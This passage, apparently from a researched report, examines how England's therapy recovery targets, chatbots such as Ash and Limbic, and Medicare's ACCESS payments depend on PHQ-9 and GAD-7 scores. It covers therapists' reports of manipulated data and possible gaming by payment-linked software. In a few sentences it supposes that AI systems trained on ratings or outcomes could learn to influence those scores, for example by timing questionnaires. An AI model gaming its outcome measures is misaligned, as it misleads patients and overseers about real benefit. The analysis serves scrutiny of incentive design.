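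If the target had driven out counselling, counselling's share of treatment should have fallen. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report* (Moller, Ryans and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of courses of each therapy, so readers can calculate the shares.

| Year | CBT | Counselling | Counselling as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 95,149 | 30,985 | 25% |
| 2015/16 | 119,744 | 40,933 | 25% |
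| 2016/17 | 146,711 | 58,253 | 28% |
| 2017/18 | 176,166 | 74,106 | 30% |

The first three years cover only depression and anxiety, while the last covers all conditions, so the change in the final year may not be real. The table still shows no sign of decline. *The comparative effectiveness and efficiency of cognitive behaviour therapy and generic counselling* reports that 29.2% of patients in a national audit from earlier in the decade received counselling and 69.3% received CBT.

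The recovery target also gives services little reason to drop counselling. In 2017/18, 47.4% of CBT courses and 47.0% of counselling courses ended in recovery. Moller and colleagues, three of whom had worked for the counselling association, take this as a challenge to the preference for CBT. They also suggest that counselling may be more efficient because it produces more recoveries per session. That measure is misleading because it makes any short treatment look efficient, including a useless one given to people who were about to recover anyway.

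Counselling seems to have narrowed in a different way. Since 2018 the programme's counsellors have had to train in Counselling for Depression, a standardised version with a manual. Vicki Palmer, a counsellor who runs a service in the south-west, told BACP that when a service misses its targets, NHS England may send in a support team, which often removes other kinds of counselling without retraining the counsellors. This is only one person's account, but it directly links missed targets to what services offer. But Catherine Hayes, who teaches the standardised version, said the training made individual counsellors who had become very structured listen more and advise less.

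### Session limits

NHS England tells services not to set arbitrary limits on the number of sessions, but one counsellor working mainly with refugees and asylum seekers told BACP that they could offer at most six. Their clients used to come back for further sets of six, until managers objected that anyone who came back had clearly not been helped the first time. The managers then told the counsellor to stop seeing these clients altogether, because their results were lowering the service's recovery rate.

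Intensive treatment normally lasts longer than six sessions. *Latent variable mixture modelling and individual treatment prediction* compared similar patients who had only high-intensity treatment, and reported an average of 11.2 sessions for both CBT and counselling. Palmer defended short courses as fairer, saying that long treatment for some people keeps others waiting. She also said that counsellors in GP practices had never offered more than six to eight sessions and that there was plenty of evidence for brief therapy.

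The recovery target is probably not the main cause of tight session limits. Patients who have more sessions tend to recover more often, so a service trying only to raise its recovery rate would offer longer courses. Some of the London services removed their caps. A shortage of therapists and the targets for access and waiting times encourage shorter courses. The manager of an inner-city service told BACP that the targets were "well-nigh impossible when put together".

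### What the PHQ-9 misses

The PHQ-9 has no questions about whether patients see their friends, get on with their children or understand why they became ill. Another of the programme's questionnaires, the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, measures how far a person's problems interfere with work, home life and relationships, but its scores don't count towards recovery.

*Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools*, a 2022 study of telephone sessions in low-intensity treatment, suggests that practitioners use the daily-functioning scale differently because it doesn't count towards recovery. They gave patients the scale in most of the sessions but didn't discuss the answers. The study recommends that if a patient's PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score improves but their daily life doesn't, the practitioner should deal with this before treatment ends. A practitioner who looks only at the two scores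 that count won't notice the mismatch.

Patients' own accounts of what the form misses are harder to find. In a discussion that Sly Saint (2020) started on a forum used by people with ME (chronic fatigue syndrome), one patient described trying to answer the questions during counselling. The counsellor agreed that the patient should separate their physical illness from their mood, but the patient found this impossible. The form asks about tiredness, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, and a patient who has all three nearly every day scores 9 without being sad at all. One more symptom on several days brings the total to 10, the threshold for a clinical case. Therapy could therefore count as a failure for someone with these symptoms even if it lifted their mood completely.

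A forum thread is weak evidence of how common this is, since people mostly post when they are unhappy with a service. A former therapist in the programme wrote in the thread that most of their patients felt neutral about the weekly forms and some found it encouraging to watch their scores fall.

### How answers can change

A patient with little anxiety and a final PHQ-9 score of 11 would count as recovered if only two answers changed from "more than half the days" to "several days". Therapists can influence answers unintentionally, much as an AI model trained on its users' ratings may learn to influence those ratings.

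*Use of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) in Practice* (Ford, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) analyses a consultation in which a patient doubted that she was depressed. The doctor did not read out the form as written and offered only some of the possible answers, which made her symptoms seem more severe. The doctor then used the result to justify a treatment she had resisted. The case shows that the person asking the questions can change the score, although this was a single medical consultation outside the programme, and the score went up instead of down.

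The same thing could happen in the programme. The study of telephone sessions found that practitioners gave the questionnaires inconsistently, and raised doubts about how valid the scores were. *Factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire and Generalized Anxiety Disorder Questionnaire* found that PHQ-9 scores from telephone and face-to-face sessions were comparable, but that average GAD-7 levels differed. If a patient fills in the first form in one setting and the last in the other, part of the change in the anxiety score may come from the switch.

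### What therapists say managers asked for

Elizabeth Cotton, the researcher who had criticised the programme's treatment of drop-outs, ran four surveys of therapists between 2016 and 2020. In the best-known one, an online survey of 650 programme workers in 2019, 41% said that someone had asked them to manipulate data about patients' progress. The British Sociological Association and Cotton's own article, The Conversation's *Mental health services in England are being Uberised*, describe what respondents reported:

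- Managers encouraged therapists to coach patients towards positive answers.
- Managers asked for patients to repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive.
- When patients stopped coming without telling the service, managers encouraged therapists to fill in the forms for them. One therapist's manager had suggested completing forms on clients' behalf "to get the best results".
- One therapist had instructions not to upload extra questionnaires that would reveal a specific anxiety disorder, so that the patient could leave treatment as a recovery.

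Leaving out the extra questionnaire works because the programme uses the GAD-7 instead, and someone with a severe phobia can score quite low on it.

The two accounts differ on which questionnaires the coaching involved. The British Sociological Association describes questionnaires that asked for patients' views of the service, while Cotton's article describes ones that patients fill in after each session, which sound like the symptom forms. The difference matters because satisfaction scores don't affect the recovery rate. The other practices, completing a form for an absent patient and leaving an anxiety questionnaire out of the record, could each change the official result directly.

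The 41% is probably not a good estimate for the whole workforce, because therapists who had come under pressure had more reason to answer the survey. It may also include therapists who were asked but didn't comply, and some who were only asked to check an odd-looking record. Still, 41% of 650 is about 270 people, which is a lot of complaints even if almost nobody else in the programme had one. In another of Cotton's surveys, 58% of the 223 respondents working in the programme had raised concerns about patient care, compared with 38% of all 1,500 therapists who replied.

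Other evidence supports the claim that targets put staff under strain. BACP cites a 2017 survey of NHS psychological therapy staff, organised by the British Psychological Society and a partner group, in which 43% had felt depressed in the previous week. Pressure to meet waiting-time and recovery targets was among the main reasons they gave. This strain makes manipulation more plausible, but it doesn't show that any happened.

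### The NHS reply and the lack of an audit

Claire Murdoch, the NHS's national mental health director, responded to Cotton's findings in the *Independent* article *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021). She said that patients give their opinions of the service outside sessions, without the therapist there, and told therapists with concerns about data collection to report those concerns to their professional body.

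This answers the allegation about satisfaction forms but not the ones about symptom scores. PoliticsHome reports that NHS trusts often ask patients to score themselves at the end of a session. The therapist may well be there at the time. If somebody else fills in a form for a patient who has stopped coming, the patient can't object to it.

An independent audit could settle much of this, for example by asking a sample of patients whether the recorded answers were theirs. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Second Round of the National Audit of Psychological Therapies* (2018) checked services against ten standards covering access, appropriateness, acceptability and outcomes. But its data date from about 2012, too early to confirm or refute what therapists described in 2019. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, investigated the integrity of the programme's data but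 had published nothing by 2018, as Scott complained. The former therapist on the ME forum wrote in 2020 that the office had dropped the investigation because of Brexit and had no plans for another.

Services' own documents can be ambiguous too. Wright and colleagues' project to raise a London service's recovery rate included a plan to "prevent inappropriate second measures", meaning second sets of questionnaires for patients the service considered outside the programme. This may have been honest record-keeping, because someone who came only for advice shouldn't appear in the figures as a treated patient. But a less scrupulous service could use the same rule to keep unpromising patients out of its results.

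Two studies of patients give a rough idea of how common false scores could be. Among the accident claimants whom Scott interviewed, only six of the 25 with usable scores had recovered on the questionnaires. If services had routinely recorded failures as recoveries, these claimants should have had good scores despite still being ill. In West Yorkshire, about three quarters of the recovered patients whom Ali and colleagues followed had not relapsed by the second month after discharge, when the service's figures no longer depended on their answers. Scott's group was tiny and Ali's were volunteers from one service, so manipulation could still be common elsewhere. But these results are hard to reconcile with most of the programme's recoveries being false.

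## How outcome scores reach AI systems

In England's services, scores influence treatment through supervision and payment. A company that runs an AI system can respond to its users' scores in more ways.

### Three routes

The PHQ-9 scores of people who use a depression chatbot could shape it by three routes.

- Training: the company uses the scores as a training signal. The training process does the optimising, but it can't learn from a conversation until the user has filled in a later questionnaire.
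- Choosing between versions: the company gives one version to half of its new users and another to the rest, compares their scores after six weeks and keeps the better one. Product managers do the optimising, and each comparison gives them one answer.
- Payment or approval: an insurer pays for each user who improves, or a regulator decides whether the company may sell the chatbot. Neither of them touches the model. The company does the optimising, by looking for whatever will satisfy them, and it may wait months for the result.

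Payment for each improved user also gives the company a reason to use the other two routes.

In Britain, makers of AI medical devices must by law keep monitoring them after they go on sale, both for safety problems and for changes in the balance of benefits and risks, according to a report by the medical devices regulator, the MHRA, on its AI Airlock pilot. Frequent retraining complicates this monitoring, because the model that patients use in June may not be the one that the regulator assessed in January. In *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, Templeman-Coleman (2026) describes how an NHS England team used the same programme to explore ways for makers to improve such devices quickly while keeping patients safe.

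### Why companies turn to faster signals

A final PHQ-9 score is a poor guide to whether any particular reply was good. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They sent an average of 82 messages a week for six weeks, or about 490 each, and their average PHQ-9 score fell by 4.7 points over that time. Even if Ash caused the whole fall and every reply contributed equally, each reply lowered the score by only about a hundredth of a point. Measurement error alone moves a person's score by about 2 points. Some of the fall may also be due to other treatment, since 24% of users were seeing a therapist and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

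Averaging over many users removes much of the noise, but it takes a lot of them. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a company needs roughly this many users for each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the final scores and d is the true difference between the versions. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Ash users' PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 6 at week six, so a company would need about 560 users per version to detect a difference of one point. A new way of opening conversations might improve scores by only a tenth of a point, and detecting that would take about 56,000 users per version.

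A company that tests many versions on fewer people will often pick a winner by luck. If it tries 20 equally good versions on 200 users each, the top-scoring version can be expected to score 1.87 × 6 ÷ √200 = 0.8 points above the average by chance.

The delay also causes problems. A reply that challenges a user's gloomy belief may upset them tonight but help them next month, while a reply that simply agrees may do the reverse. By the time the final score arrives, the company may have replaced the model that wrote the replies.

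Companies have good reason to use signals that arrive within minutes or days, such as a rating at the end of a conversation, a return visit or a completed exercise. These are easier to link to a particular reply, but less closely related to health. People may come back to a chatbot because it helped them, because they are lonely or because they are getting worse, and those who have recovered may stop using it.

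Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, measured how well use of the chatbot Ash predicted improvement. 1,284 new users answered questionnaires at the start and after four weeks about their sleep, relationships, life satisfaction and how often they left home. After allowing for users' first answers, the number of active days, sessions or minutes each explained only about 0.6% to 1.2% of the differences at week four. The number of messages had no clear connection with any of the four outcomes. All the measures of use, including messages, better predicted whether people felt that they and Ash were working towards shared goals, but they still explained only about 2% of the differences. Training a chatbot to maximise use would therefore be a very indirect way of training it to improve people's lives.

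The study of 299 users is a stronger reason for caution. Hull and colleagues sorted the users into three groups by how their symptoms and social lives changed, and combined days, minutes and words into one measure of engagement. They concluded that greater engagement was associated with better outcomes, but their coefficients support this for only two of the groups.

| Group | Share of users | Difference in two-week PHQ-9 change with one standard deviation more use |
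|---|---|---|
| Non-responders | 57.2% | 0.8 points worse |
| Improving | 37.1% | 0.5 points better |
| Rapidly improving | 5.7% | 2.0 points better |

In the largest group, heavier use was associated with worse changes in depression. People have more reason to open the app when they feel worse, so this doesn't show that Ash harmed anyone. But a company can't tell in advance which group a new user will fall into. If it rewarded the model for every extra hour of conversation, it would be rewarding what is, if anything, a bad sign for more than half of users.

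A better early signal is the working alliance, meaning how far a user feels understood by a therapist (here, a chatbot) and how far the two agree on goals. Users' ratings of the alliance at week two explained about 9% of the differences in PHQ-9 outcomes at week six. These ratings are available a month before the final score, although some users may have given high ratings because they were already feeling better.

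### ieso's analysis of therapists' messages

ieso, a British company, provided NHS patients with CBT in which patient and therapist typed to each other in real time. This left a complete written record of every session. In *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (2020), Michael Ewbank and colleagues at ieso analysed about 90,000 session transcripts from 17,572 patients.

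Researchers trained a model to sort what therapists wrote into 24 categories, such as setting an agenda, giving praise or using CBT techniques for changing thoughts and habits. They then compared the amount of each category with patients' results on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Patients were more likely to show reliable improvement if their therapists used more of the CBT techniques, and less likely to if their sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy.

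This model learned to recognise types of message without the outcome scores. The researchers used the scores afterwards, in an ordinary statistical comparison. They also added up what therapists did over many messages, so they did not have to decide how much credit each reply deserved for the outcome.

The results can't show that the techniques caused the improvement, because a CBT exercise is easier to work through with a patient who is already getting better. Somebody in a crisis may need to talk about housing instead. A therapist or supervisor can take that into account when using the findings. But if a developer rewarded a chatbot for producing more messages in the categories associated with improvement, training would push it to use the techniques whether or not the patient was ready for them.

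### How Slingshot AI trains Ash

Among makers of deployed systems, Slingshot AI comes closest to describing training on outcomes. *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) describes three stages in training the company's model, Ash. The model first learned from a large collection of behavioural health data, and the company's clinical team then refined it. Finally, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, improves it using "signals from the conversation", both immediate and longer-term.

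Hull and colleagues describe the first two stages in more detail. Slingshot AI started with a general-purpose language model and trained it on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts. The company refined the model with examples of therapeutic conversation, clinicians' annotations and human feedback on the model's replies, and had collected 15,500 annotations by September 2026. Hull and colleagues don't mention using changes in symptom scores as a reward, and they note that Ash had no access to users' scores when generating replies.

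Accounts of the third stage are vaguer and come mostly from people with something to sell:

- Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* reports that Ash uses reinforcement learning with human feedback to improve from its interactions with users.
- Rosenberg, in *Building the Foundation Model for Mental Health*, adds that training draws on "implicit signals in every conversation" and aims at a good alliance and long-term changes in behaviour. Aaron Rosenberg is a partner at Radical Ventures, which invested in the company.
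- Van Swearingen and colleagues write that purpose-built mental health chatbots, as a class, use rewards focused on health improvement and clinical appropriateness, in addition to or instead of use and satisfaction. They don't say how anyone measures health improvement for this purpose.

Rosenberg names one technique, Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this method the model writes several alternative replies to the same message, and each gets a score. The training software then calculates

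advantage = (score of this reply − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

and makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. A real user sees only one of the alternatives, so no later PHQ-9 score can exist for the others. A developer could get round this by building a second model that predicts how each reply would affect the PHQ-9, but the training would then depend on the prediction, including any mistakes in it.

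Nobody has shown that any deployed chatbot, Ash included, trains directly on changes in PHQ-9 scores. Slingshot AI's "longer-term signals" could include them, but the phrase could also refer to return visits or users' reports about their goals.

Safety is easier to score than recovery because the evidence is in the conversation itself. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge to search 20,000 real conversations with the Ash app for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge flagged 800, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's safety classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 cases, and in three of them Ash had not provided crisis resources. A developer can trace each of those three failures to particular replies and correct it within days.

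### What the Ash study found

The first version of Hull and colleagues' study, released in 2025, covered 305 users and classed 48% of them as non-responders. The revised version follows 299 users for up to a year and classes 57.2% as non-responders.

| | Start | Week 6 | Week 10 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who answered | 299 | 217 | 159 | 185 |
| Average PHQ-9 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
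| Average GAD-7 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |

These are substantial falls, and fewer than 3% of the users who answered at week six had deteriorated on either questionnaire. But after a year the average GAD-7 score was still above the English programme's cut-off of 8. The study also had no control group, which is one reason it is unlikely to convince sceptics, according to the health news site STAT, quoted in ClearHealthCosts (2026). Hull and colleagues answer that the improvement exceeds what other studies have found in control groups. That is some reassurance, but unlike those control groups, the users in this study were recruited through adverts on Meta.

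The study's users were also selected, much as patients are in England's recovery rate. It included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who tried Ash and gave up immediately is missing. The researchers also excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or serious current suicidal thoughts, which is sensible for safety but leaves a group that is easier to help. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot AI employees, another holds advisor shares, and the fifth has received a research grant from the company.

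More recent evidence has a similar weakness. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning Among Users* (2026) found that active Ash users reported better mental and physical health than people who had registered but stayed inactive. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people chose for themselves whether to be active.

Regulators have restricted Ash without waiting for better outcome data. The app blocked users in Illinois after the state passed a law against AI therapy (Fortune, 2025). Ash left the British market in January 2026, and its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for such products, according to conference slides by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health. It was still available in the United States in August 2026.

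### Limbic's tools in England

Limbic, a London company, makes Limbic Access, a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services that helps people refer themselves. It asks about eligibility and contact details, and has them fill in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026) describes how the chatbot then infers the most likely diagnoses, flags risk and writes a report for the clinicians. If somebody indicates a high risk of suicide, it directs them to emergency services and alerts the therapy service.

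Limbic first piloted its chatbot with 7,176 patients at one provider. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, by Max Rollwage and colleagues, then used data on 64,862 patients from nine services. Some of its authors developed and sell the chatbot. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* summarises the results as shorter waits, fewer dropouts and a higher likelihood of recovery among patients who used the chatbot.

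A clinician who knows about a patient's symptoms before the first assessment could well make better decisions, so a real benefit is plausible. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the chatbot, and those who chose it may have been more comfortable with technology or more motivated. The timing of the questionnaires could also matter. Services don't usually collect them at referral, when many people feel at their worst. If a service used those early scores as its starting point, a patient who got better while waiting could count as a recovery. With a later starting point, the same patient might already have been below the cut-offs and not counted.

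Limbic Access also affects who comes forward. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (2024), Johanna Habicht and colleagues studied 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that had adopted the chatbot and by 6% at comparison services, with larger increases among ethnic and gender minorities. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, offers a likely reason. Its bisexual and gender minority participants preferred self-referral because it was anonymous and spared them from being judged. On this evidence, the chatbot widened access, whereas a tool that selected easy cases would be expected to narrow it.

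The company's second product, Limbic Care, is an app that supports patients between therapy sessions. Habicht and colleagues (2025) compared 150 group CBT patients who used the app with 94 who used ordinary workbooks, across five NHS services. The app users attended more sessions and recovered more often. This study was not randomised either, and the researchers work for Limbic.

None of these studies describes Limbic training its models on recovery. In England, outcome scores are more likely to influence its products through their buyers, because a service that has to meet a recovery target has a reason to buy a tool whose published results include higher recovery rates.

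### What each system controls

English services have three ways to raise their figures without providing better therapy. They can change who enters treatment, when patients fill in the questionnaires or what happens in sessions. AI systems differ in how many of these they control.

| System | Who enters | Timing of scores | What the patient hears or reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ieso's analysis | No control | No control | Therapists decide; the findings could guide them |
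| Ash | Its maker sets the terms of use; users choose to join | The app offers questionnaires every two weeks | Every reply |
| Limbic Access | Gathers eligibility information; clinicians decide | Adds scores at referral | The referral conversation |
| Limbic Care | The therapy service decides | The therapy service decides | Support between sessions |
| Unpacked, Limbic's planned US service | Limbic finds and enrols patients | Limbic measures throughout | An AI voice agent delivers the therapy |

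In Van Swearingen and colleagues' study, Ash users first saw the questionnaire at the end of their first session and had up to seven days to complete it. Some first scores may therefore already reflect a good or bad conversation with the chatbot.

Unpacked combines all three kinds of control with payment for results. Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap* offers American doctors' groups a full course of CBT by phone for their older patients, free to the group because Medicare will pay Limbic according to measured outcomes. Limbic will search insurance claims for the patients "who'd benefit most", enrol them, provide the therapy and track their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Licensed clinicians will supervise each patient's care, and the patients' own doctors must approve the first contact.

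## Medicare's ACCESS programme: care software paid on the same questionnaires

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began paying companies according to how far their patients' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores fall. The payments are part of a ten-year experiment called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which also covers diabetes, chronic pain, and heart and kidney risks. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays a flat yearly amount per patient and lets each company choose the treatment. CMS's *Request for Applications*, which set the original rules, allows software to treat patients directly under a clinician's supervision, so an AI product can provide most of the treatment.

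ACCESS is a hard test of the lessons from England. Up to half of a company's income depends on questionnaire scores, compared with 5% or less in some English contracts. The same software may also treat the patient and hand out the questionnaires.

### What CMS pays

For depression and anxiety, CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a price of $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for an optional follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this ($144 and $72). The patient owes the rest, unless the company waives it for everyone. CMS pays the first half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the patient's year is over.

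The company receives the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet their targets. Below that, the formula is

payment = full amount × (share of patients who met their targets ÷ 50%)

A company can lose at most half the full amount, so it keeps at least $72 per patient if it bills for the whole year. CMS can also expel companies with very poor results.

For a company with 100 patients, the full Medicare share is $14,400. Between 25 and 50 successes, each extra one earns the company 2% of that, or $288. Outside that range, an extra success earns nothing. A company expecting 45 successes therefore has a strong reason to find five more, by good means or bad. CMS plans to publish every company's results, adjusted for differences between their patients, which would give companies that have already passed 50 some reason to keep trying.

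CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a threshold that rises with each year of participation. But the payment rules in force until the end of 2027 keep it at 50% for everyone, including companies in their second year.

### The score targets

The target on each questionnaire depends on the patient's first score.

| First score | PHQ-9 target | GAD-7 target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Fall of at least 5 points | Fall of at least 4 points |
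| 9 or less | Final score of 9 or less | Final score of 9 or less |

A patient counts as a success only if they meet both targets and the company submits all the required questionnaires on time. To join at the $180 rate, patients must score at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires.

Unlike England's measure of reliable improvement, these rules require patients who start with high scores on both questionnaires to improve on both. But they accept a smaller fall on the PHQ-9 than the 6 points England requires to rule out measurement error, and a patient who starts at 10 or more does not have to finish below a cut-off. Ben, whose PHQ-9 score fell from 24 to 12, would count as a success, while Ann, whose score fell from 10 to 9, would not.

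That seems fairer to both of them, but the rules can also be generous. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 19 counts as a success while still seriously depressed. A patient also counts as a success if their GAD-7 score falls from 14 to 9 while their PHQ-9 score rises from 3 to 9, which England would treat as reliable worsening. CMS describes the required falls as the smallest clinically meaningful change, not as the goal of treatment.

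### Patients who stop answering

England's recovery rate leaves out patients who quit before a second treatment session. CMS keeps patients in the calculation if they leave the programme or lose contact, and counts them as failures unless the company has already reported a success.

Suppose a company has 100 patients, loses 20 of them and meets the targets for 38 of the other 80.

- Counting everyone, 38% succeeded, so the company earns $144 × 38 ÷ 50 = $109.44 per patient.
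- If CMS counted only the 80 who remained, 47.5% would have succeeded, and the company would earn $144 × 47.5 ÷ 50 = $136.80 per patient.

The difference is $27.36 per patient, or $2,736 across all 100. The real payments would be lower in both cases, because a company can't bill for months when it isn't actively caring for a patient.

Under this rule, a patient who drops out counts as a failure, and so does one who stays without improving. A company therefore gains nothing by either losing or keeping a patient who was going to do badly, and keeping them costs more.

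The rule may be hard for chatbots to meet. In Hull and colleagues' study of Ash, only 159 of the 299 users answered the questionnaires at ten weeks. If all the others had counted as failures, 150 of the 159 (94%) would have needed to meet both targets for the group to reach 50%. That looks unlikely, because the average GAD-7 score had fallen by only about 4 points. But a company in ACCESS would have more reason to chase up missing answers, and several months to do it.

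CMS excludes from the calculation patients who move outside the area where the company is licensed and those who become ineligible. If "ineligible" includes patients who develop a condition that the programme excludes, such as suicidal thoughts, the figures would omit some of the worst outcomes.

A company also has 60 days after enrolling a patient to submit the first scores, and CMS removes the patient from its list if it misses the deadline. A company could wait a few weeks, see who was still using its app and submit scores only for them. This would raise its published success rate but not its income if the rate stayed between 25% and 50%, because in that range it earns $288 per success however many patients it has. The formula therefore removes much of the financial reason to select patients this way.

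### Who gets enrolled

An English service would do better on its target by treating Eve, who would go from 14 to 7 on the PHQ-9, than by treating Dee, who would go from 24 to 13. Under ACCESS, both would count as successes. CMS set targets relative to each patient's first score partly to give companies less reason to avoid severely ill people.

This probably works. When Wheeler and colleagues applied a similar rule to English patients, severely depressed people met it about twice as often as mildly depressed ones. But Eve would have met the target without treatment, because her score would still have fallen to 8. CMS would pay as much for the one-point improvement therapy gave her as for the nine-point improvement it gave Dee.

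The requirement to meet both targets gives companies a different reason to select patients, because they would do better by recruiting people who have depression or anxiety but not both. Suppose every patient has a 60% chance of meeting the target on any questionnaire where they start at 10 or more. Someone who is depressed but not anxious then has about a 60% chance of success. Someone with both problems has a 36% chance if the two scores move independently, and somewhat more in practice, because depression and anxiety often improve together.

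It could do so partly by advertising directly to patients, which companies are allowed to do. CMS itself excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar I disorder, severe eating disorders or advanced dementia, among others. These exclusions resemble the English ones and are mostly sensible for a service delivered through an app. They also remove many of the most severely depressed people, whom companies would otherwise have an incentive to treat because of the targets.

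Companies may propose further exclusions on grounds of patient safety, with a justification of up to 500 characters. They can't exclude a whole condition, and CMS has to approve each request. A company could describe patients who are hard to help as unsafe to treat, so much depends on how closely CMS checks each justification.

Another rule could discourage companies from sending patients elsewhere. To avoid paying twice for the same care, CMS reduces a company's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services, including psychiatric assessment, with another provider. If 20% do, the company keeps 80 ÷ 90 = 89% of its payment. Maine's contracts for addiction treatment, by contrast, seem to have encouraged providers to send patients elsewhere.

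Several rules limit the damage. Companies must refer patients whose needs they can't meet, and patients remain free to see anyone. CMS caps the loss at 25% and applies only the larger of this cut and the one for poor outcomes.

CMS originally counted a first session of talking therapy with another provider towards this limit, but later took it off the list. A patient can now see a therapist elsewhere at no cost to the company, and the company still gets the credit if the patient improves.

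### When the final score is taken

CMS's original rules required final scores at the end of the 12 months, even if a patient had met the targets earlier, "to ensure outcomes are sustained". CMS dropped this requirement in the later payment document. Companies can now report success in depression and anxiety up to 180 days before the 12 months end, and it still counts even if the scores later rise. For the heart and kidney conditions, they can report only 90 days early.

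Companies also have 60 days after the end of the year to collect final scores, so these can come from any time between day 185 and day 425. A company can repeat the questionnaire until the patient has a good week and then report that score. Under ACCESS a later bad score doesn't undo the success, whereas in England it would replace the earlier good one.

Fay's PHQ-9 score varies randomly around 11 whatever treatment she gets. If she is retested on one fixed day, her chance of scoring at least 5 points below her first score is about 7%, averaged over all the first scores that would qualify her for the programme. If the company instead asks her every month and reports the first success in eight attempts, her chance is about 31%. Real patients' moods vary more than Fay's, so the true effect could be larger.

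One advantage of early reporting is that a company in ACCESS, unlike an English service, can keep treating a recovered patient without putting its figures at risk. It also has to stay in touch with the patient to bill for the remaining months. However, the rules accept periodic check-ins as active care, so the patient may not get much more treatment.

Ignoring later scores matters because relapse is common, as Ali and colleagues found in West Yorkshire. Under ACCESS, a patient could fall from 18 to 13 by January, return to 18 by July and still count as a success. If that patient began a follow-on year with the same company, the starting score would be 18, and another 5-point fall would count as a second success. If the patient moved to a different company, that company could claim the full first-year rate.

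CMS will still collect the later scores for monitoring and evaluation, so it should be able to see how many successes last. It could also use the scores to set stricter rules after 2027.

### Who asks the questions

Companies collect the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers themselves, mainly through a website or app, with telephone or paper as alternatives. CMS is much stricter about blood pressure. Patients can't type in their own readings, and the cuff has to transmit each one with a timestamp. No device can measure depression this way, so the result depends on what the patient tells the company.

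CMS bars companies from changing the questionnaires' wording, answer options or question order, and from preselecting answers. It will ask for screenshots of what patients see. It can audit companies at random or because their data look suspicious, and recover payments for scores that they can't substantiate. Each company also needs a physician who takes responsibility for its care and makes reasonable checks on its data.

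These rules would have stopped the doctor in Ford and colleagues' study from offering only some of the possible answers. Audits could also uncover forms that staff had filled in for absent patients, especially if auditors contacted the patients. But an app could follow every rule and still influence the scores. For example, it might learn to give the PHQ-9 at the time of day when a patient usually feels best, which the screenshots would not reveal.

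At the end of treatment, patients also answer one question about how much they have changed, on a seven-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". Companies must submit the answer, but it doesn't affect their payment, so they have less reason to influence it. CMS plans to use these answers to adjust the targets. It would also have good reason to investigate if a company's PHQ-9 scores fell sharply while most of its patients reported no change.

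ACCESS originally required companies to submit a 12-question form about how well patients could look after themselves, get around and take part in ordinary activities. CMS has since made the form optional, but hopes to develop a payment measure from it later.

### The control group

ACCESS has a randomised control group, which England's programme has never had. Before a patient can join, the company checks with CMS whether they are eligible. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten of these patients to the control group. They can't join that part of ACCESS for 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare care.

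The control group should show whether ACCESS as a whole helps patients or saves money, but it doesn't affect what companies earn. If half of the control patients improved by 5 points without the programme, a company whose patients did the same would still receive full payment.

The comparison may also reveal little about depression itself. Patients in ACCESS fill in the questionnaires as part of their care, while control patients would have to answer a survey. CMS plans to use insurance claims, surveys and other data. Claims alone would show whether patients went to hospital and what their care cost, but not whether they felt better.

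Judging individual products will be harder. In *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (Rebernik, 2026), the psychiatrist Robert Trestman doubts there will be enough data on any one technology to tell whether it helps. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 50% of a company's patients would improve, compared with 40% of the control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluators would need about 2,100 people who had tried to join through that company. With an even split between treatment and control, they would need only about 770.

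Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant, also writes in the same article that people who sign up may be more comfortable with apps or more active about their health than other patients. The control patients volunteered too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results may not apply to older people who would never have enrolled.

CMS may change the 90:10 split or end the randomisation after the first year. If it finds that ACCESS improves care without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming care, the government can consider making the programme permanent.

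### Who has joined and what critics say

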